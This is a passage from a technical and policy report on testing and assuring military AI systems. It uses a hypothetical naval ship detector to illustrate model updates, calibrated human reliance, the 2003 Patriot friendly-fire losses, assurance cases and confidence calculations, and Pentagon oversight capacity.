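The plan should compare each version with both its predecessor and the version originally approved. If each update may add up to half a percentage point to the miss rate for small boats, ten updates could add five points without any of them breaking the rule. IMDRF addresses this by asking manufacturers to assess changes both individually and together, and to keep meeting the performance requirements of the authorised device.

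A regulator that authorises a plan accepts a procedure before anyone has seen the versions it will produce. That is reasonable if the tests in the plan can detect a bad update, but the plan itself isn't evidence that an update is good. Generative AI makes such tests harder to specify because its outputs are more open-ended. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards.

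## How users learn when to rely on the system

An analyst with up-to-date evidence about the detector still has to decide whether to rely on it for the image on her screen. The detector may have a miss rate of 3% over thousands of test images, but this image is hazy and was taken at dusk. If she applies the average to every image, she will trust the detector too much in conditions where it does badly and waste time rechecking images where it rarely fails.

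Calibrated reliance means relying on a system's output where it is right and overriding it where it is wrong. Nobody can do this perfectly without already knowing the right answers. Users can come closer if they learn the conditions in which the system tends to fail, or how to spot signs of an error.

### Measuring calibrated reliance

Evaluators can measure reliance with images whose contents they know. Suppose an analyst works through 2,000 images, half of which show a ship. For each image, she says whether she sees a ship, learns whether the detector flagged it, and then gives a final answer. The detector misses 3% of ships and wrongly flags 3% of the images without ships.

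| Detector's output | Images | Analyst accepts | Analyst overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, ship present | 970 | 960 | 10 |
| No flag, no ship | 970 | 965 | 5 |
| Flag, no ship (false alarm) | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| No flag, ship present (miss) | 30 | 27 | 3 |

The analyst accepts 1,925 of the 1,940 correct outputs, or 99%, and overrides 27 of the 60 wrong ones, or 45%. The 45% combines two very different rates. She rejects 80% of the false alarms, which at least give her something to check, but catches only 10% of the misses. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the term commission errors for following wrong advice, such as a false alarm, and omission errors for failing to act because the system did not prompt the user, as with a miss.

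Evaluators also need to compare the analyst and detector together with each of them alone:

| | Ships missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 50 | 40 | 95.5% |
| Detector alone | 30 | 30 | 97.0% |
| Analyst with detector | 37 | 11 | 97.6% |

The analyst and the detector together are more accurate than either alone, but they miss more ships than the detector does by itself, because the analyst dismisses ten of its correct flags and catches only three of the ships it missed. If the navy let her add flags but not remove them, the same decisions would leave 27 misses and 35 false alarms.

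Accepting a correct output doesn't prove reliance, since she may have seen the ship herself. In a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 asked people for an answer both before and after the advice. Evaluators can then look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two such measures:

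- Relative AI reliance is the share of her own errors that the analyst corrects when the detector is right. If the detector was right on 75 of her 90 initial errors and she switched on 60, it is 80%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of her own correct answers that she keeps when the detector is wrong. If she was initially right on 45 of its 60 errors and kept her answer on 27, it is 60%.

In the other 18 cases, she gave up a correct answer after seeing the detector's output. She accepted only six false alarms in all, so at least 12 of the 18 were ships that she had found herself.

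### Why trust surveys measure something else

It is easy to ask analysts how much they trust the detector, but their answer is a single judgement about the whole system. Two analysts might both rate their trust at six out of seven, even though one accepts every output and the other overrides most of the wrong ones. People may also rely on a system they distrust if they have no alternative.

Users' ratings of a system can even contradict their behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one group, the model argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions, and the students learned the correct answer after each. On the fifth question, the model disagreed with them again,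 and they adopted its answer 61% of the time. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. The researchers had picked a fifth question that each student was unsure about, which probably made the students easier to persuade.

Confidence can also rise without better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and showed them first an AI system's answer and then an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5, but accuracy barely changed, from 50% to 49%.

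### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how people learn a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In their online game, players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. Players who accepted Marvin's advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players could not learn the task itself and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

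Players learned when to rely on Marvin, but they lost money while learning. One player had a version of Marvin that failed on all small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that colour didn't matter.

The researchers tested 25 players in each condition and found that simple error patterns were easier to learn. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it also failed on a second, such as small circles. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features. They could still learn a pattern when Marvin was sometimes right on objects that fitted it. But when Marvin failed on 85% of those objects and on 15% of all others, players made the best choice only about half the time and hardly improved.

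Analysts can learn the ship detector's pattern of errors if it fails on most wooden boats at night and hardly ever elsewhere. Practice will help much less if its failures are scattered, and the navy will need another safeguard, such as a second reader. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers should sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy to get errors that people can predict. That seems reasonable when someone checks the outputs, though the game in their study left out the professional knowledge analysts could use to spot errors.

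### When an update undoes what users have learned

In a companion study, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues updated Marvin halfway through a 150-round game, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Scores improved when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced new ones, players did worse than with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

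This can happen because of the payoffs. Over 100 objects, a player who knows the old pattern accepts 80 correct recommendations and earns $3.20. In the most extreme case, all 15 of the new version's errors fall outside the old pattern. If she plays as before, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns only $0.20. Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $3.40.

The researchers measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. When they retrained a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, it became more accurate overall, but its compatibility was only 40%. Developers can raise compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily during training. In the experiments, a moderate increase in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but a large one could reduce it more.

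The retrained ship detector in the previous section found 45 ships that the old version had missed, but missed 25 that the old version had found. Its compatibility on ship images is 1,915 out of 1,940, or 98.7%. But for small boats by day, compatibility is at most 96%, and misses rose from 5 to 20. Analysts who had learned to skip unflagged daytime images would need to be told to start checking them for small boats.

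### Which aids help

Cohen and colleagues also tested what to show alongside an AI system's answer. They gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The system was right on six of the ten, so participants' accuracy is 0.6 times the share of its correct answers they accepted plus 0.4 times the share of its wrong answers they corrected.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
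|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations beat the 60% that people would have scored by accepting every answer. Even this group failed to correct more than half of the system's errors.

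These explanations did not have the same benefit for visual puzzles. In a study of 100 people, the AI's answer raised accuracy from 25% to between 54% and 61%, and no additional aid made a statistically significant difference. People with a written explanation corrected 16% of the wrong answers, compared with 38% for those who saw probabilities, but each group had only 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance. A reader can check a verbal argument step by step, which may be why explanations worked better on the LSAT. The analyst's task is closer to the puzzles, so the navy shouldn't assume that written explanations will help her.

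Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results in the studies they reviewed. Second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, improved reliance. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, nor did common explanations based on examples or on the features behind an output. Twenty of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise. Experts can rely too little on AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors who saw only the AI's suggestion answered wrongly in 21% of cases where the suggestion was correct, compared with 13% for online participants.

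*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people question an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. When shown the underlying assumptions, people judged most accurately whether the plans and drafts contained errors. A similar aid for the detector might be a note that its output assumes a clean lens.

There is more consistent evidence that practice with feedback helps users learn when to rely on a system. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI system's confidence score whether its answer was correct, and told them after each judgement whether they were right. Over 50 rounds, people with an overconfident system improved from 55% to 87% correct, and those with an underconfident one improved from 62% to 88%. When high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong, 44% of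 people failed to learn this. The scores in the study separated right from wrong answers unusually well, so an analyst would probably learn more slowly from a real detector's scores.

Without feedback, people may not learn when to rely on a system. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people who received feedback followed a consistently correct assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People who received no feedback followed the correct assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. An analyst at sea usually works without feedback, because nobody tells her about the ships that she and the detector both missed.

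### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March, a battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and killed both crew members. In the second incident, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

A series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot system could misclassify aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, 2007). Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the findings did not reach crew training, tactics or operating procedures. Hawley concluded that users either did not know about the problem or did little in response. They continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

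The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, without focusing on how to identify false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley puts the decision time at under ten seconds. A crew who knew about the risk of false alarms could have questioned the classification in a minute, but would have had little chance to do so in ten seconds.

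The inquiry also found many other contributing factors. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The criteria for recognising a hostile missile were too broad. Better training alone might therefore not have saved the aircraft.

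The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriot units also fired at two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18% of their 11 engagements. The crews needed to know the second kind of figure, the chance that a target the system called hostile was really friendly. That chance depends on how common each kind of target is, as it did with the unflagged images in quiet waters and in the strait.

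Hawley put much of the responsibility on developers, trainers and commanders, who had let the crew's job change from operating the system to supervising it without updating the training. Commanders also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017).

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training. When the Army tested improved software in 2006, the test unit completed its training events but did not meet the performance objectives. Friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still frequent in the test.

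### Getting known limits to users

An operating manual should turn test results into instructions, so that users don't have to work out what to do themselves. For example, if the system misses 30% of small boats at night, the manual should tell analysts to check every night image themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. The results from the Marvin game suggest that these descriptions should be few and simple.

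On-screen warnings can remind the analyst of a limit when it matters, but only if they are selective. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unflagged images contain a ship. If the software warns her about 50 images, five of which contain ships, one check in ten finds a ship. If it warns her about 500, nine of which contain ships, only about one check in 56 finds one, and she may start to ignore the warnings.

In training, analysts should see many more failures than they would in normal use, and learn the right answer after each one. They also need to see the detector be right under the same conditions, or they may learn to override it every time. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. After training, trainers should measure how many correct and wrong outputs each analyst accepts, because attendance doesn't show whether she has learned anything.

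Analysts will also discover failures that testers missed, and they need a quick way to report them from their consoles. The Patriot programme had the test findings but did not get them to the crews, so the navy should make a named person responsible for confirming each reported failure, warning the other units, and updating the manual and training.

### Rare failures and long good runs

Analysts are unlikely to learn about rare failures from their own experience. In the quiet waters described earlier, one unflagged image in 290 contains a ship. An analyst who carefully checks 100 unflagged images has a 71% chance of finding no ships. If she then looks less carefully, her confidence can keep growing even as her checks become weaker evidence, because an image in which she overlooks a ship looks empty to her.

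*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment shows that wrong advice can strongly mislead professionals, but it doesn't show how much the accurate start contributed, because all the radiologists had it.

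The navy can show the analyst more failures by mixing in old images of ships that the detector is known to miss. If one unflagged image in 100 is such a test, she will see 59 of them in 5,900 images. If she finds the ship in all 59, the navy can claim with 95% confidence that she overlooks fewer than 5% of ships of that kind. The test images must look like ordinary ones, and the software must identify each one as soon as she answers, so that she gets immediate feedback and nobody sends a patrol after a ship that isn't there. These tests cover only known failures, so a second analyst should also recheck a random sample of unflagged images without seeing the first analyst's answers.

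## From evidence to the decision to field

By this stage, the navy has test results, records from the detector's limited first use, and measurements of how well analysts rely on it. It must still connect this evidence to a claim about the planned use, look for weaknesses in that connection, and decide whether the claim is strong enough to act on. An assurance case sets out the connection in writing.

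### An assurance case for the ship detector

Suppose the navy wants analysts in the shipping lane to skip most unflagged images. The main claim is that over the next twelve months, the present version of the detector will miss at most 5% of ships in images from the present camera in that lane. Engineers support it with four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
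| The detector misses at most 5% of ships in images like those in the test | 60 misses in 2,000 images from a sealed test set | Images from the same flight are alike |
| The test images match the lane | A year of radar records on ship types and times | Traffic may change |
| The labels are right | A check of 500 random labels against radar | Radar may also overlook small wooden boats |
| The system and its surroundings will stay much the same, or the navy will notice a change | Version control, weekly monitoring and triggers for a retest | Salt may cloud the lens between checks |

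If all four sub-claims are true, the miss rate in the lane should be within the limit. This reasoning also assumes that nothing else could make the lane differ from the test. An assumption like this is a sideclaim in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking assurance cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend writing sideclaims down separately because much of the remaining doubt about an argument often concerns them.

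Engineers also bring evidence into the argument in two steps, so a reviewer can accept the measurement but reject the conclusion. They first state what they measured, here 60 misses in 2,000 images. They then state what it means, here that the miss rate on such images is below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

Evidence is useful when it is much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a detector misses about 3% of the ships in a large test. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% would do at least this well in about half of all such tests, while one with a true miss rate of 5% would do so less than once in 10,000. A signed statement that the labellers worked carefully would probably exist whether or not the labels were right, so it adds little evidence that they were.

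Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim or a step in the reasoning might be wrong. Suppose one reviewer objects that the 2,000 images came from only 100 flights. If results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.05, the images provide about as much information as 1,026 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3.7% to about 4.1%, which still supports the claim. The objection about salt is harder to answer with data, but the navy can have the crew clean the lens before every flight. If it has no way to check for wooden boats that radar misses, it can limit the claim to larger vessels or accept a residual doubt, meaning a known weakness that remains in the finished case.

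### The Pentagon's framework and Assurance 2.0

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for building assurance cases across the US Department of Defense. Most of the team worked for CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. The main claim in every assurance case is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life.

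Developers first divide this claim into sub-claims and write an assurance plan that states what evidence they need and who will review it. They then test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the assurance case. After release, they monitor the system, control changes to it and reassess it when something important changes, because it counts as assured only while this work continues.

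The framework combines evidence on safety, security, law and performance, which separate offices usually review. Kapusta and colleagues describe how this division can leave a danger unnoticed. Security testers might look only for familiar software weaknesses in a robot, while a safety board checks only its mechanical reliability. Both could approve a robot that moves dangerously when shown a deliberately altered image.

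Assurance 2.0 sets stricter standards for the argument itself. Assessors check that each claim follows from the claims below it and that engineers have dealt with every defeater. They should accept the case only if no credible new information would change their judgement. They may leave doubts unresolved if the risks are small enough, but they have to count them, because ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

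Under the Pentagon framework, each programme chooses its methods, sets its acceptable level of risk and assigns roles. A system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case, so lenient stakeholders could accept a weak argument. A programme could make this less likely by using the framework to organise the work and Assurance 2.0 to examine the reasoning.

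### Putting one number on an argument

An admiral may want to know how confident to be in the whole case. Suppose assessors are 90%, 85% and 80% confident in three sub-claims. The overall figure depends on how the sub-claims are related:

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 55% |
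| All are necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk, in shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 86.5% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and the doubts are independent | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The detector's four sub-claims are all necessary, so one of the first two calculations would apply. The third would suit separate claims about day, dusk and night. The last would suit a laboratory test, a simulation and a sea trial that each support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the first two for every argument but now limit them to special cases, because the result falls as sub-claims are added. With 100 independent sub-claims at 99% each, the result would be 37%.

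Bayesian networks can represent more complicated relationships. An assessor draws an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences and states the probabilities, and software calculates the rest. Suppose a bad detector has a 5% chance of passing a test if the labels are good and a 60% chance if they are bad, and the labels are good with 90% probability. Its chance of passing is then 10.5%. If it takes two tests and an assessor treats them as independent, its chance of passing both is 1.1%. But if both tests use labels from the same team, the network gives

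0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 3.8%.

The second test is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems. The answer still depends on the probabilities the assessor enters, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that those in their example were "plucked from the air". They value such networks mainly for exploring which assumptions matter.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets assessors leave some of their belief uncommitted. Suppose a laboratory test gives 70% support for the claim and 10% against it, with 20% uncommitted, and a sea trial gives 60%, 20% and 20%. When an assessor multiplies the two sets of figures, 20% of the total falls on combinations in which one source supports the claim and the other opposes it. Dempster's rule discards these conflicting combinations and scales the rest up to 100%. The result is 85% for the claim, 10% against it and 5% uncommitted. This is more support than either source gave,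 even though they partly disagreed. The rule assumes the sources are independent, and researchers have proposed many alternatives to it.

Others score the development process. Pomales and Charnetzki propose a trustworthiness metric based on checklists, with questions such as whether the requirements specify how to monitor the model. They use the answers to advise testers, who should test up to the hardware's limits if developers have defined them, and otherwise until the hardware fails. This is a sensible way to plan tests, but the score is evidence about the development process, so it would be a poor measure of confidence that the detector misses few ships.

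### Implausible results

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway, both NASA researchers, tried to reproduce each method's published example and then changed the inputs to see whether the result still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine methods and had no suitable example to work from for the other three.

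One study applied a method based on Dempster–Shafer theory to an argument that a system was safe from 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, support for the safety claim was 80%. When the evidence for one hazard was made strongly unfavourable, support fell only to 77%, which the method still treated as acceptable. Describing 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard then reduced support to 8%, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

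Another method, which used a Bayesian network, gave 90% confidence that a system was safe when assessors were 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete. When they were only 0.1% sure, it still gave 86%. A third method scored the people who compiled and checked a list of hazards on whether they were independent of each other, had attended the relevant workshops and had records of their competence. The score didn't depend on what the records showed, so two engineers with a documented history of incompetence could score very highly.

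Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that any of the methods worked. Only two had been tested empirically. One was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, which used the same data to set the method's parameters and to assess it. The other was tested only by a survey, in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until someone has shown that they give trustworthy results.

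### Whether unquantified judgement is worse

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But they also give an example of misleading numbers, from before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on risk figures that understated the uncertainty.

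They argue that their method avoids the counterexamples because assessors calculate confidence only after accepting the argument as sound. An argument with strongly unfavourable evidence about one hazard would fail before this calculation. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim. If assessors are 90% confident in the sub-claims but only 0.1% confident in the sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete, overall confidence is 0.09%, not 86%.

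The counterexample about dividing hazards has only a partial answer. If two hazards have equal weight and confidence levels of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. If assessors split the first hazard into ten, each at 95%, and weight all eleven equally, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because smaller pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence. A simpler remedy is to weight hazards by their share of the risk, so that the ten new hazards together still count for half, though someone has to judge those shares.

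The reply also does not show that higher confidence figures go with fewer accidents. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether those figures predict accidents. Until such studies exist, the navy could reasonably use the calculations to find the weakest part of a case or to compare two plans for gathering evidence, but it should not field a detector merely because its case scored above 90%.

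### What residual doubt does to a strong claim

Even a rough estimate of the chance that an argument is wrong can change the overall risk greatly. Let a be the probability that the argument is right, r the failure probability if it is, and w the failure probability if it is wrong. The overall failure probability is

a × r + (1 − a) × w.

Suppose engineers argue that a system fails on one demand in ten million. There is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and in that case the system fails on one demand in 100. The overall figure is

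0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001, or one in 1,000.

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. The table shows what would reduce it.

| Change | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | one in 1,000 |
| Engineers argue for one failure in 100 million | one in 1,000 |
| Further review halves the chance that the argument is wrong | one in 2,000 |
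| A backup limits the failure probability to one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong | one in 10,000 |

Making the claim stronger has almost no effect. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini make the same point in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, with figures closer to aviation's. If assessors are 99% sure that a system fails once in a billion demands, and it would fail at most once in 1,000 if they are wrong, the overall probability of failure is about one in 100,000 per demand. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly a careful assessment can be wrong.

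The requirement is even harder to meet if nobody can put an upper limit on the system's probability of failure. Bishop and colleagues calculated in 2011 that, to treat a failure probability of one in 1,000 as certain before any operation, an expert would have to be 99.91% confident that the probability was no higher than one in 10,000. A doubt of 0.1% or more would be too much, however low the claimed probability.

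Experience soon reduces the doubt, which is one reason to start small. After 500 demands without a failure, the worst-case figure in the first example falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 13,000. The worst case is then a system that fails about once in 500 demands.

The formula also matters for systems with modest targets. Suppose the navy's case supports a miss rate of 3%, but there is a 10% chance that the case is wrong and the true rate is 30%. The expected miss rate is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7%, which is above the limit of 5%.

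Estimating the chance that an argument is wrong also takes judgement. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. They also recommend fallback claims. For example, if the evidence for a claim of one failure in 10 million is flawed, separate evidence might still support a claim of one in 10,000.

### Weighing the evidence against need, cost and delay

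The admiral has to compare the detector with what the navy would do without it. Suppose analysts now have time for only 70% of images and find 95% of the ships in those, so they miss 33.5% of all ships. If they confirm every correct flag from the detector, the expected miss rate falls to 5.7%, or to 30% if the assurance case is wrong. Fielding the detector therefore makes sense even though it may not meet the 5% limit. If 1,000 ships pass each month, waiting three months for more tests would mean missing about 830 more ships.

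In another region, analysts may have time to look at every image and miss only 5% of ships. If they skipped unflagged images, they would save work but probably miss slightly more ships. The evidence about the detector is the same in both regions, but the admiral could reasonably field it in one and wait in the other.

A pressing need can justify accepting more risk, but it does not make the argument more likely to be right. Testers should therefore report their confidence without adjusting it for urgency or cost. Whoever decides to field the system should record the claim, the remaining doubts and the reason for accepting them. Otherwise, people may later take an exception made under urgency as proof that the system met its requirements.

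British regulators expect operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. After the Sizewell B reactor was licensed, members of a government advisory group considered a matching principle for evidence, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". Under this principle, the navy would have to gather more evidence whenever it could do so at reasonable cost. Bishop and colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody had taken up the idea.

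### Independence and capacity at the Pentagon

A decision-maker can weigh evidence fairly only if someone has the independence and the staff to produce and check it. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen operational testing of US weapons for more than forty years. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut its workforce and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law.

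In June 2026, GAO reported that the office's authorised civilian posts had fallen from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then risen to 45 in January 2026. The group that oversees land and expeditionary warfare went from 19 posts to five. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, for several reasons. Even with fewer programmes, the number per post rose from about three to almost four.

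The changes streamlined some processes. But the officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said the cuts made it more likely that forces would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. GAO relied largely on the officers' accounts for these effects, so its findings are better evidence of reduced oversight than of worse weapons. The damage could take years to appear, because flaws that no one looked for go unrecorded until the weapon fails.

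GAO also reported that officers feared the armed services would use a faster acquisition route to avoid some operational tests. It asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee programmes that use this route.

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy while speeding its adoption. CDAO oversees this work and also leads AI adoption. This gives it a broad view of both, but the same office has to promote AI and question it. Since August 2025, CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

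The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts at that time. GAO recommended that CDAO address its staffing needs, define who does what in the forum where officials are meant to resolve problems with Responsible AI, and set how often the forum meets.

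### The dispute over speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made speed a priority. It called for an "AI first" fighting force, set new deadlines for development and directed the department to measure how new systems affect missions. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. The strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*).

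The department argues that rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and that a useful system helps nobody while it waits for approval. Kapusta and colleagues add that uncertainty about requirements has slowed adoption, and that separate reviews force developers to repeat tests and write slightly different reports for each office. They expect clear and consistent requirements to save time without weakening the evidence. The department also says Responsible AI can speed adoption, because people hesitate less to use systems they have reason to trust.

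Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate what it fields. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it. In May, the department went from one to eight companies whose advanced models it could use on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or facilities. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects.

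Rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because if nobody has found out how a model fails, operators may follow its wrong advice or stop using it. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude model to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This shows how fast such a system can work, but not whether the targets were the right ones.

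Removing a duplicate report saves time without reducing confidence, but removing a test may take away the only evidence for a claim. A 30-day limit would also restrict what testers could claim. If the navy flew its detector twice a day and got one independent ship image from each flight, it would have 60 images after 30 days. If the detector missed no ships, that would be just enough to support a claim that it misses at most 5% of them, but supporting a claim of 1% would take about five months. The navy could meet the deadline by using the detector only where the 5% claim is enough, while it continues testing.

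### Outside auditors for AI companies

The US government has also sought outside checks on the companies that build the most advanced models. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

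Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January. The auditors will therefore start before those standards are due. They will also work for the companies they examine, which creates the same conflict of interest as when a supplier pays its certifier. Even a thorough audit of a company's model and controls would not measure how well a detector built on that model finds ships in fog, so the navy would still have to test the detector.

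## Systems built on general-purpose models and agents

The ship detector takes an image and returns a flag, so testers can judge it one image at a time. A general-purpose language model can answer questions, write plans and operate other software. Developers turn such a model into an agent by adding tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and a control program that calls the model repeatedly until the task is complete.

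Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a shared picture of the vessels around a group of warships. It selects which radar, aircraft or sonar to query next, combines the replies, updates the picture and stores the information for the next watch. Evaluators call this sequence of steps a trajectory. A correct final picture doesn't prove that the steps were sound, because the agent might have identified a tanker correctly from an outdated report. *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), counts a right answer reached by a wrong path as a false positive, because the success may not be repeated.

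Armed forces are already buying agents. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight in its announcement, but the methods described so far are better suited to testing a detector than an agent.

### From single steps to whole missions

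Suppose that updating the picture takes 20 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single error spoils the result, the agent's chance of success is

0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 82%.

To succeed on 95% of missions, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

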